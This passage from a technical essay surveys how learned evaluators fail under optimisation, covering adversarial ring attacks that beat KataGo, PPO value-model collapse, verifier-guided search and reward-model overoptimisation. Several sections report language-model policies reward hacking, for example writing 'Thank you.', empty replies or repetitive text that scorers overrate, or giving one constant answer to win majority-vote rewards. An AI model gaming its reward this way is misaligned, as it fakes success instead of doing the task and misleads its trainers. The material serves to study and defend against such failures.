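|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the protected version of KataGo, but the unprotected version did no better at 4,096 visits, losing 97.3% of its games. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with that many visits. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search reduced the adversary's success, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

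KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a lost game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture. Its search therefore started from badly wrong values and usually didn't look far enough ahead to correct them. The adversary was a weak player that lost to human amateurs, and it beat KataGo by exploiting a particular error.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

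### Why self-play did not find the attack

In self-play, the same network chooses the moves for both sides. If it wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the defender has no reason to protect the ring. The attacker's search uses the same estimate, so surrounding the ring looks like a waste of moves. The attacker therefore rarely tries it, and the defender keeps winning games that contain such rings, so real game results support the wrong estimate.

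Random exploration is unlikely to reveal the attack, just as it is unlikely to reveal that an action is better than its estimate. If an attack needs ten unusual moves and the policy plays each with 1% probability, the attack will appear about once in 10²⁰ games. A single random move partway through can also ruin it.

In theory, some idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a network trained on a limited number of games may not. Strategies can also beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats human professionals but loses to the adversary, which loses to amateurs. Training an opponent only to play Go well would be unlikely to produce the adversary's strategy.

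An evaluator may fail because a pattern is hard to learn, as well as because it was trained on too few examples. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes chess positions that depend on parity (for example, whether a number of moves is odd or even), in which Leela Chess Zero struggles to find the winning move. A network might need very many examples to learn such a pattern, or might learn a shortcut that works only in common positions.

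### Training against the attacks

KataGo's developers tried to fix this by adding the missing positions to the training data. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This worked against the original adversary, which eventually won none of 50 games against a version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against a protected version with 4,096 visits.

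Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025). For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. KataGo played the latest adversary in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They thought a convolutional network might not recognise a large ring as a whole.

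The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program. One figure in the table, the 27% at 65,536 visits, comes from *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the work.

| Defence | New adversary | Wins, with KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Ring attack | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 |
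| Added positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the last round | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 78% at 65,536 |

No defence stopped every new adversary, though each made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute, but it almost stopped winning when that program searched more. The vision transformer's result is less comparable because that program was weaker and needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players.

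In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input includes the moves that the rule forbids, so it had the information it needed.

The defence generalised narrowly over the nine rounds of training. With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and it continued to beat the earlier adversaries. But the next adversary could usually win again by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it, variations that people find equally easy to defend against. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so a faster way to find new attacks would allow training on many more of them.

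Since the vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, convolutional networks cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. They cite ResTNet, another project from 2024, whose mixture of the two architectures evaluated a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but still made mistakes. They also suggest, but did not test, training against a varied population of opponents, which could include players that attack positions the main program wrongly evaluates as safe.

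## Do value models for language models fail in the same way?

Value models for language models fail in similar ways. Their errors build up over long answers, and both search and training find wrong responses that score well. But many of the evaluators that failed were never trained on their own estimates, so bootstrapping explains only part of the failures.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same next state, so the environment is deterministic. In training on maths problems, a program usually checks the final answer and gives the only reward, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With these rewards and γ = 1, the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will reach the right answer.

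Researchers use estimates of this probability as a baseline, as part of a bootstrapped advantage, or as a score for selecting or rewarding reasoning steps. An error in the estimate has a different effect in each case.

### A baseline cannot bias the policy

The simplest policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to G∇log π(a|s), which makes tokens more likely if a high return followed them. Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the return G leaves the average change the same, because

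E[b(s)∇log π(a|s)] = b(s) Σ_a π(a|s)∇log π(a|s)

= b(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = b(s)∇1 = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline can be any function of the state, however inaccurate, as long as it does not depend on the action.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, a right answer gets a reward of 1, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of answering correctly. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one.

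| Baseline | Update after a right answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (the true value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

Using the true value as the baseline removes all the variance in this example. With a baseline of 10, the average update is still correct, but single updates are almost useless, and training would need about 360 times as many samples as with no baseline to measure the average equally well.

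### Bootstrapping brings the errors back

PPO normally computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up TD errors with decreasing weights:

Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

If λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and Â_t is the return minus V(s_t), so the value model is only a baseline. If λ is below 1, some of its later estimates remain. Writing each estimate as the true value plus an error ε gives

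Â_t = (the advantage computed with true values) − ε_t + (1 − λ)(ε_{t+1} + λε_{t+2} + λ²ε_{t+3} + …).

The term −ε_t depends only on the current state, so, like any baseline, it does not bias the policy. The other errors do, because they belong to states that the chosen token led to.

For example, suppose two ways of continuing a proof are equally good, but the value model rates the text after one of them 0.2 too high. At λ = 0, the estimated advantage of that continuation is also 0.2 too high. At λ = 0.95, the advantage includes about half of the error if the error persists for 14 tokens, and nearly all of it if it persists for 100. At λ = 1, the advantage includes none of the error.

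### Why long answers collapsed

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied PPO on problems that need a long chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its test scores fell. The program that checked the answers did not reward short responses, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages and found that they were systematically higher for tokens near the start of a response than for later ones.

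They traced this to the common practice of initialising the value model as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished text a low score. Its scores therefore rise as the response gets longer, even if the chance of success doesn't change. Suppose the value estimates climb from 0.2 to 0.7 over the first hundred tokens while the true value stays at 0.5. Each TD error is then 0.005 too high. With λ = 0.95, these errors add about 0.1 to the advantage of the first token, but only about 0.02 to the advantage of a token five places before the end of the climb.

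PPO's usual setting of λ = 0.95 also made the value model's errors slow to correct. At that setting, a reward at the end of a response has a weight of only 0.006 in the value target of a token 100 places earlier. Almost everything else in that target comes from the value model's own estimates, and these responses can run to thousands of tokens. This is the same horizon problem that arises in robot tasks and combination locks.

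Yuan and colleagues changed PPO in two ways and called the result VC-PPO. Before training the policy, they trained the value model on the actual outcomes of the policy's responses. During policy training, they set λ = 1 for the value model's targets, so the model no longer bootstrapped, and kept a lower λ for the policy's advantages. On questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, VC-PPO scored 41.9%, compared with 5.6% for ordinary PPO.

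Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while the value model still learned from outcomes. The AIME scores were 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Some bootstrapping in the advantages helped, probably because the lower variance outweighed the bias. They claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias here, but their derivation removes only the baseline. The later value estimates remain in the formula, so a poor value model would still bias the policy.

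Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added five further changes. One of them sets the policy's λ according to the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l).

This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000, so the advantage always draws on about the same fraction of the response. The table shows scores on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each question.

| Method | Score |
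|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO with the same λ for policy and value model | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| DAPO, which has no value model | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

Removing any one of the other four changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The drops were largest for the three changes that concern the value model and λ, which is strong evidence that value errors caused the original collapse. Three repetitions of the full method all scored 60 or 61.

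### What critic-free methods give up

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, avoids these errors because it has no value model. It samples a group of responses to the same question and gives every token in response i the advantage

(rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a right response gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. The rewards come from checked answers and the baseline is the mean reward across answers to the same question, so the method does not bootstrap. That mean includes the response's own reward, but with eight responses this only shrinks the average update by an eighth before the division by the standard deviation.

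GRPO loses information about which part of a response mattered. Suppose a solution is sound for 900 tokens and then contains a slip that ruins the answer. GRPO penalises all its tokens equally, including the 900 good ones. An accurate value model's estimate might stay near 0.6 until the slip and then fall to 0.1, which would assign the penalty to the slip. GRPO also gets no training signal from a question if the responses in the group are all right or all wrong.

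*VAPO* argues that value models have a higher performance ceiling for this reason, and because they have lower variance and can carry over what they learn from one question to another. VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% of the training steps, but it differed from DAPO in other ways, including an extra term that trains it to imitate correct answers. *VAPO* also reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used PPO with Monte Carlo estimates, did only about as well as the critic-free methods. A value model used only as a baseline may therefore add little, but the projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

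### Scores for each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, where a step is typically a sentence or paragraph. It can be used to choose between unfinished solutions or to supply extra rewards in training, and in both uses its score is the target of optimisation. Labelling the steps by hand is expensive.

Math-Shepherd, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in 2024, gets its labels from rollouts. A language model completes each partial solution several times, and a program checks the answers. If 3 of 10 completions are right, the step's label can be 0.3, or 1 because at least one succeeded. The fraction is a Monte Carlo estimate, so an error in one step's label doesn't spread to other steps. But the method takes a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution needs 80 completions at eight per step. The labels also measure whether the model can still reach the answer, which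 is not quite the same as whether the step is correct, because a model may recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one.

The outcome-supervised value model is a version that takes less compute. It labels every part of a sampled solution by whether that solution ended correctly. This is also a Monte Carlo method, with a single sample per step.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, used temporal differences instead. The target for a step before the last is

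r + γV(s′), cut off below at 0 and above at 1,

where s′ is the solution after the next step and r depends on the length of the step and on a label that marks it as correct or incorrect. With the constants in the paper, a correct step earns between 1 and 2. Its target is therefore 1 whatever the next estimate is. An incorrect step earns between −10 and 0, so its target is 0 unless the penalty is smaller than the discounted next estimate. If the code follows these formulas, the one-step version of TDRM bootstraps, but takes most of its information from the labels.

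TDRM's scores changed more smoothly from step to step than those of a model trained on step labels alone, and its average TD error was 0.174, compared with 0.281. As the earlier sections showed, a lower TD error does not mean that the values are more accurate. The better test is how well the scores pick answers. When Zhang and colleagues used the scores to choose one of 1,024 solutions to each of 500 maths problems, TDRM's choice was correct 58.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on step labels, a difference of 11 problems. Targets set two or three steps ahead gave 56.2% and 56.8%, so the advantage depended on target length.

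Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on a mixture of TDRM's score and a reward for checked answers. The best weight on TDRM's score was only 0.2, which did slightly better on average than checked answers alone. With other reward models and no checked answers, the two smallest policies collapsed, one from an average score of 11.0 to 1.5 or lower. The TDRM policies were stable, but they were also trained on checked answers, so these runs don't show that TD learning kept them stable. The main comparison also doesn't show whether TD targets are better than rollout labels like Math-Shepherd's, because the paper's main text does not give the source of its step labels.

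| Evaluator | What its training targets contain | Does it bootstrap? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's value model with λ = 0.95 | The final reward and its own later estimates | Yes |
| The value model in VC-PPO and VAPO | The final reward | No, but the policy's advantages do |
| GRPO's group average | Nothing, since it is not a learned function | No |
| Outcome-supervised value model | The result of one sampled solution | No |
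| Step model with human or rollout labels | The labels | No |
| TDRM | Step labels and its own next estimate | Yes |

### Searching with a verifier

In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained models called verifiers to judge solutions to mathematical word problems. Later work used verifiers to judge partial solutions, which lets them direct a search. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested such a search using an outcome-supervised value model and a step model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels as verifiers, neither of which learns by bootstrapping.

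At each step of Yu and colleagues' beam search, the language model writes eight continuations of each of b partial solutions, the verifier scores them all, and the search keeps the best b. They compared this with writing b complete solutions independently, and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions is correct. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage the search gained or lost against independent sampling on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty.

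| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-supervised, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome-supervised, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Step model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Step model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

A verifier helps a lot when only one solution is allowed. With 32 solutions, the search does worse than independent sampling at every difficulty level, although it generates about eight times as many candidate steps. Results are even worse on the hardest problems when neither the language model nor the verifier has trained on problems of that level.

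To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed the partial solutions many times to see which could still succeed. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the outcome-supervised model, the search had at some point held at least one partial solution that could still succeed, then discarded all of them. A search must keep a good path at every selection, so the risk of losing them all grows with the number of selections. If each of ten selections keeps a good path with probability 0.95, all ten do so only about 60% of the time. Independent sampling does not discard partial solutions, so it cannot fail in this way.

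Coverage makes independent sampling look better than it would in many applications, because a user who needs one answer must choose among the 32 solutions, and a poor verifier may choose badly. Coverage is the right measure when a program can check every solution, as in formal theorem proving. Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger verifiers or more training data would reduce the errors, though either might.

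Relying less on the verifier helped. When the search chose partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, the share of selections that kept a good path rose by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. Completing each partial solution once and scoring the complete version with the same verifier also helped, by up to 6 points. These gains were measured on single selections, not whole searches.

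### Training against step rewards

Search leaves the language model unchanged, but training can teach the model to produce whatever the evaluator overrates. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human labels for each step, without bootstrapping. It was a good evaluator by ordinary tests. When it chose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer.

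Policies trained to maximise the sum of the step rewards collapsed by training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five sets of maths problems had fallen to about 30, below the model's 39.5 before this training. The policy had learned to write steps that the reward model rated highly but that discussed the problem without solving it.

A policy can easily exploit a value defined as the sum of step rewards, because every additional well-rated step increases it. Suppose one response has four plausible steps worth 0.6 each and then an error worth −0.8, while another solves the problem in two steps worth 0.7 each. The first sums to 1.6 and the second to 1.4. Cheng and colleagues instead defined the value of a response as its lowest step reward, which is −0.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's reward as its return,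 and later steps get 0. The value therefore stays within the range of a single step's reward, however long the response is.

With the minimum, training on step rewards alone reached an average of 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from checked answers. It needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the test sets. But from training step 270, the step rewards rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on the reward model. The policy had begun to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step from the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores without information that the response would end there.

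Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this decline and raised the average to 53.3. Most of the gain came from one test of 40 questions, where the mixture of rewards scored 82.5 and either kind alone scored 60. On the other four tests, the three averages were within one point of each other. The mixture also had the highest average on two other base models, by 2 to 3 points, and those gains did not depend on a single test.

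Checking answers is not a complete defence either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards in one run, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Detecting these responses and giving them no reward did not help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

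### When the majority answer is the reward

The checked answers in these experiments require someone to know the solution. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This reward does not bootstrap, but it uses no external signal, since the model produces both the answers and the labels.

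Rewarding the majority answer worked well at first. On two of three training sets, the best scores on unseen problems matched those from training on the correct answers, and on all three the peak was about twice the original model's score. Part of the gain arises because the model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. Suppose the right answer makes up 60% of the model's attempts on 70 out of 100 problems, and 20% on the other 30, where a wrong answer is more common. A single attempt is right 48% of the time on average. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, it will be right 70% of the time, but wrong every time on the other 30 problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

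On the hardest training set, DAPO (which shares its name with the method), performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped towards its maximum. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. If the model always gives the same answer, that answer always agrees with the majority and earns the highest possible reward. The constant value function from the second section is a similar case.

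Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- Stopping early. A labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to show when performance peaked.
- Fixing the labels. When the original model supplied all the majority answers before training began, training stayed stable and reached a similar score. This breaks the feedback between policy and labels more completely than a target network would.
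- Training on easy problems. They kept the third of the problems on which the model agreed with itself most often, which needs no correct answers. This delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data, and performance came close to that of training with correct answers on the full set.

Training directly on a test set of 30 problems did not make accuracy collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model's answers to each problem soon became consistent, after which it could learn nothing more from the reward.

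Other researchers have seen the same collapse. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority-vote training failed on both sets of problems tested, and in one example the model reasoned correctly but gave "0" as its final answer to agree with the majority. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that under long training the majority reward stayed stable in only one case, a mathematics-specialised model trained on mathematical problems. A reward based on the model's own confidence collapsed even in that case, after about 200 steps.

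The early gains are also hard to interpret. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when label-free training works, and cites evidence that gains can come from test problems in a model's earlier training data, or appear even with spurious rewards. Shafayat and colleagues used only one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics, so their results don't show how much a less prepared model would gain.

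## How can one measure whether an evaluator withstands optimisation?

Researchers found the failures in the previous sections by comparing an evaluator's scores with something the evaluator had not produced, such as a checked answer, an exact endgame value or a return in a simulator. A direct test repeats this comparison while a policy or search optimises harder and harder against the score. A low TD error is no substitute, since it can go with large value errors. The test has four steps:

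1. Freeze the evaluator and set aside starting situations that it did not train on.
2. Choose a starting policy and a method of optimisation, and apply the method at several strengths, for example by keeping the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates.
3. Run the resulting behaviour to the end of the episode and record the return, using the same γ as the evaluator.
4. Plot the average predicted return and the average realised return against the strength of optimisation.

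A value function estimates the return of a particular policy π, so the test must account for how later actions are chosen. If the test uses Q to choose only the first action and follows π afterwards, an exact Q will match the average realised return at every optimisation strength. If it uses Q to choose every action, the realised return can exceed the prediction even when Q is exact, because the later actions are better than those of π.

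The predicted return usually rises above the realised return as optimisation pressure grows. This gap is not always harmful, as the earlier example with normally distributed errors showed. Over-optimisation appears on the plot at the point where the realised return starts to fall.

### Scales of pressure

The number of candidates, N, is the easiest scale to use. A tester can generate one large pool of S candidates for each starting situation and use it to calculate the result for every smaller N. The candidate with the k-th lowest score in the pool has the highest score in a random draw of N with probability C(k − 1, N − 1)/C(S, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, the top candidate in a pool of four has the highest score in half of all draws of two.

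The usual scale for a tree search is the number of positions it examines. But search corrects some of the evaluator's errors, so the curve describes the search and the evaluator together. Training steps are a natural scale for a policy, but their effect depends on the learning rate and the amount of data in each step.

The KL divergence from the starting policy gives these methods a common unit. It is the average of log(π_new/π_start) over the new policy's behaviour, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-N, the standard expression is

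KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. To derive it, let u be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. Under the starting policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N has density Nuᴺ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula.

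The derivation assumes that the same output never comes up twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is in general an upper bound. In their example, a policy produces one of two outputs with equal probability. Even if the better one is always chosen, the divergence can't exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula's value keeps growing with N. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is 0.05 nats at N = 16 and δ = 0.0001. The formula is therefore accurate for long texts but can be far off for a game with a few legal moves.

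The divergence also adds up over steps. Choosing the best of 16 complete episodes produces a divergence of at most 1.84 nats, while choosing the best of 16 actions at each of ten steps can produce about 18 nats.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare pairs of responses from a language model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised responses against each frozen proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

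The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL and the starting policy's average score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score is 0.99 at N = 16, peaks at 1.25 when N is about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction up to N = 60,000. They noted that the PPO curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

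Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

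PPO moved much further from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, targeted change can affect them a lot. KL can therefore be used to compare amounts of optimisation only within one method. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead.

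These evaluators were reward models trained on labels, not TD value functions. A TD value function has another source of error, its own targets, so its curve may have a different shape. Choi and colleagues' offline robot experiments, which varied how hard the policy followed the critic, came closer to testing a value function. But their critic kept learning during policy training, so the results combine the effect of optimising the policy with the effect of that optimisation on the critic.

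### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

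σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The number of comparisons limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data give no information about other responses, so at best the learner picks the highest of 2pM normal draws, and that maximum grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 2pM. If σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the data limit the gain to 3.9, and pressure beyond 7.6 nats, or N of about 5,400, can't raise this limit. Doubling the data raises it to only 4.1.

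Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain, but under either form the returns from more data diminish quickly.

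The theory bounds the height of the peak but doesn't explain the decline after it. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy score is the expected true reward given the data, so raising it can't lower the true reward on average. Real proxies lack this property. The experiments used no human labels, and instead of training a policy, they gave more weight to high-scoring responses in a fixed pool.

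### An old evaluator and a new policy

An evaluator often learns alongside a policy. The policy produces behaviour, people or a program judge it, and the evaluator learns from those judgements before the policy trains further. Good behaviour at the end shows that this process worked, but the final evaluator may be unable to train another policy, because its latest data come mostly from a competent policy and hardly cover the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with.

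*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether learned reward functions withstand optimisation by freezing them and training new policies on them from scratch. On HalfCheetah, the researchers varied how long the original policy trained, up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new ones worse. After the longest training, most of the comparisons involved high-reward behaviour, and few showed the transition from bad to good. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfitted to the good behaviour, though they did not test this separately.

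In a second task, an agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policy rarely went outside, and a single reward network sometimes scored places there highly. New policies trained on that network performed inconsistently, and some earned almost nothing. When new policies were trained on the average of five networks, all of them did at least as well as the original. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original policy, so testing that policy alone would not have revealed the problem. Both tasks are simple. In the small tabular tasks, training the original policy for longer did no clear harm.

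A tester can run the same check on a TD critic by freezing it, training several actors against it from different random starting points, and comparing their returns with those of the actor that learned alongside it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, added longer training to this check. Their method starts from a human-written reward function and learns a correction from comparisons between episodes. New policies trained on the corrected functions came close to the best achievable performance in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. Training for longer than during the repair improved performance in the pandemic task and did not reduce it in the traffic task. In the insulin task, where the original reward function had weighted treatment cost above the patient's health, much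 longer training eventually made performance worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for as many steps as the repair used. This is sensible, but it means the corrected function is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation. Someone who used it with a stronger learning algorithm would have to repeat the test.

### Average and worst cases

An evaluator's correlation with true outcomes on ordinary behaviour is an average-case measure. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask how badly a policy could do if only that correlation were known. They consider every possible true reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r on a reference policy's behaviour. They then seek the policy with the highest worst-case return over these functions, a max-min problem.

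Let P be the proxy reward and R the true reward, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. R consists of rP and a remainder that is uncorrelated with P. In the worst case, the remainder is lowest where the new policy goes more often than the reference policy. The new policy's average true reward is then

rE[P] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E[P]²).

E[P] is the new policy's average proxy reward. χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of (π_new/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy, where π_new/π_ref is how often the new policy reaches a given state and action, divided by how often the reference policy does.

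The formula applies to best-of-N for a single choice, where χ² = N²/(2N − 1) − 1 if outputs never repeat. The table assumes normally distributed scores and r = 0.9. All figures are in standard deviations above the average output.

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | True reward if it is jointly normal with the score | True reward in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
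| 8 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.59 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | −0.60 |

The correlation is 0.9 throughout the table. In the worst case for 100 candidates, the true reward drops steeply among roughly the top 1% of scores, which has little effect on the correlation. Measuring the correlation on ordinary outputs therefore can't distinguish the last two columns. Testing with 100 candidates would distinguish them, because most of the winners come from those top scores.

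Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise the worst-case formula in five settings, including the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations. These policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy, and their true rewards remained competitive. The better worst-case returns are partly a result of the training objective, because the policies were ranked on the same quantity they were trained to maximise.

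The guarantee also depends on r, which someone must estimate or assume. Liu and colleagues chose values from 0.3 to 0.9 by trying several and keeping the one with the best worst-case return, and they acknowledge that no principled method exists. If the reference policy never reaches a state, the correlation places no limit on the true reward there. The reported worst-case returns leave out episodes that enter such states, although a learned evaluator is least reliable there.

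A tester can also search for the worst case directly. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, do this for learned simulators, looking for the policy π that maximises

|value of π in the real environment − value of π in the simulator|.

A simulator can be right about 99% of transitions and still fail if a policy learns to keep returning to a transition it gets wrong. Dann and colleagues proved that finding such a policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with a measure of the simulator's error at each step as the reward. To test a value function in the same way, one could train a policy to reach states where the predicted return is far above the realised return. The trained adversaries in Go did something similar. If such a search finds a large error, the error is real, but an unsuccessful search may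 only mean that the adversary was too weak.

### When true outcomes are costly or hidden

All of these tests except the worst-case formula compare scores with true outcomes, and the number of outcomes limits what they can detect. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, an average over 100 runs has a standard error of 1, and halving that takes 400 runs. Rare failures need more runs, because even after 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level.

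A small budget should therefore go to strongly optimised behaviour, where errors are most likely to show. It can be enough to find a turning point, as the small labelled sample was in the experiments that rewarded majority answers.

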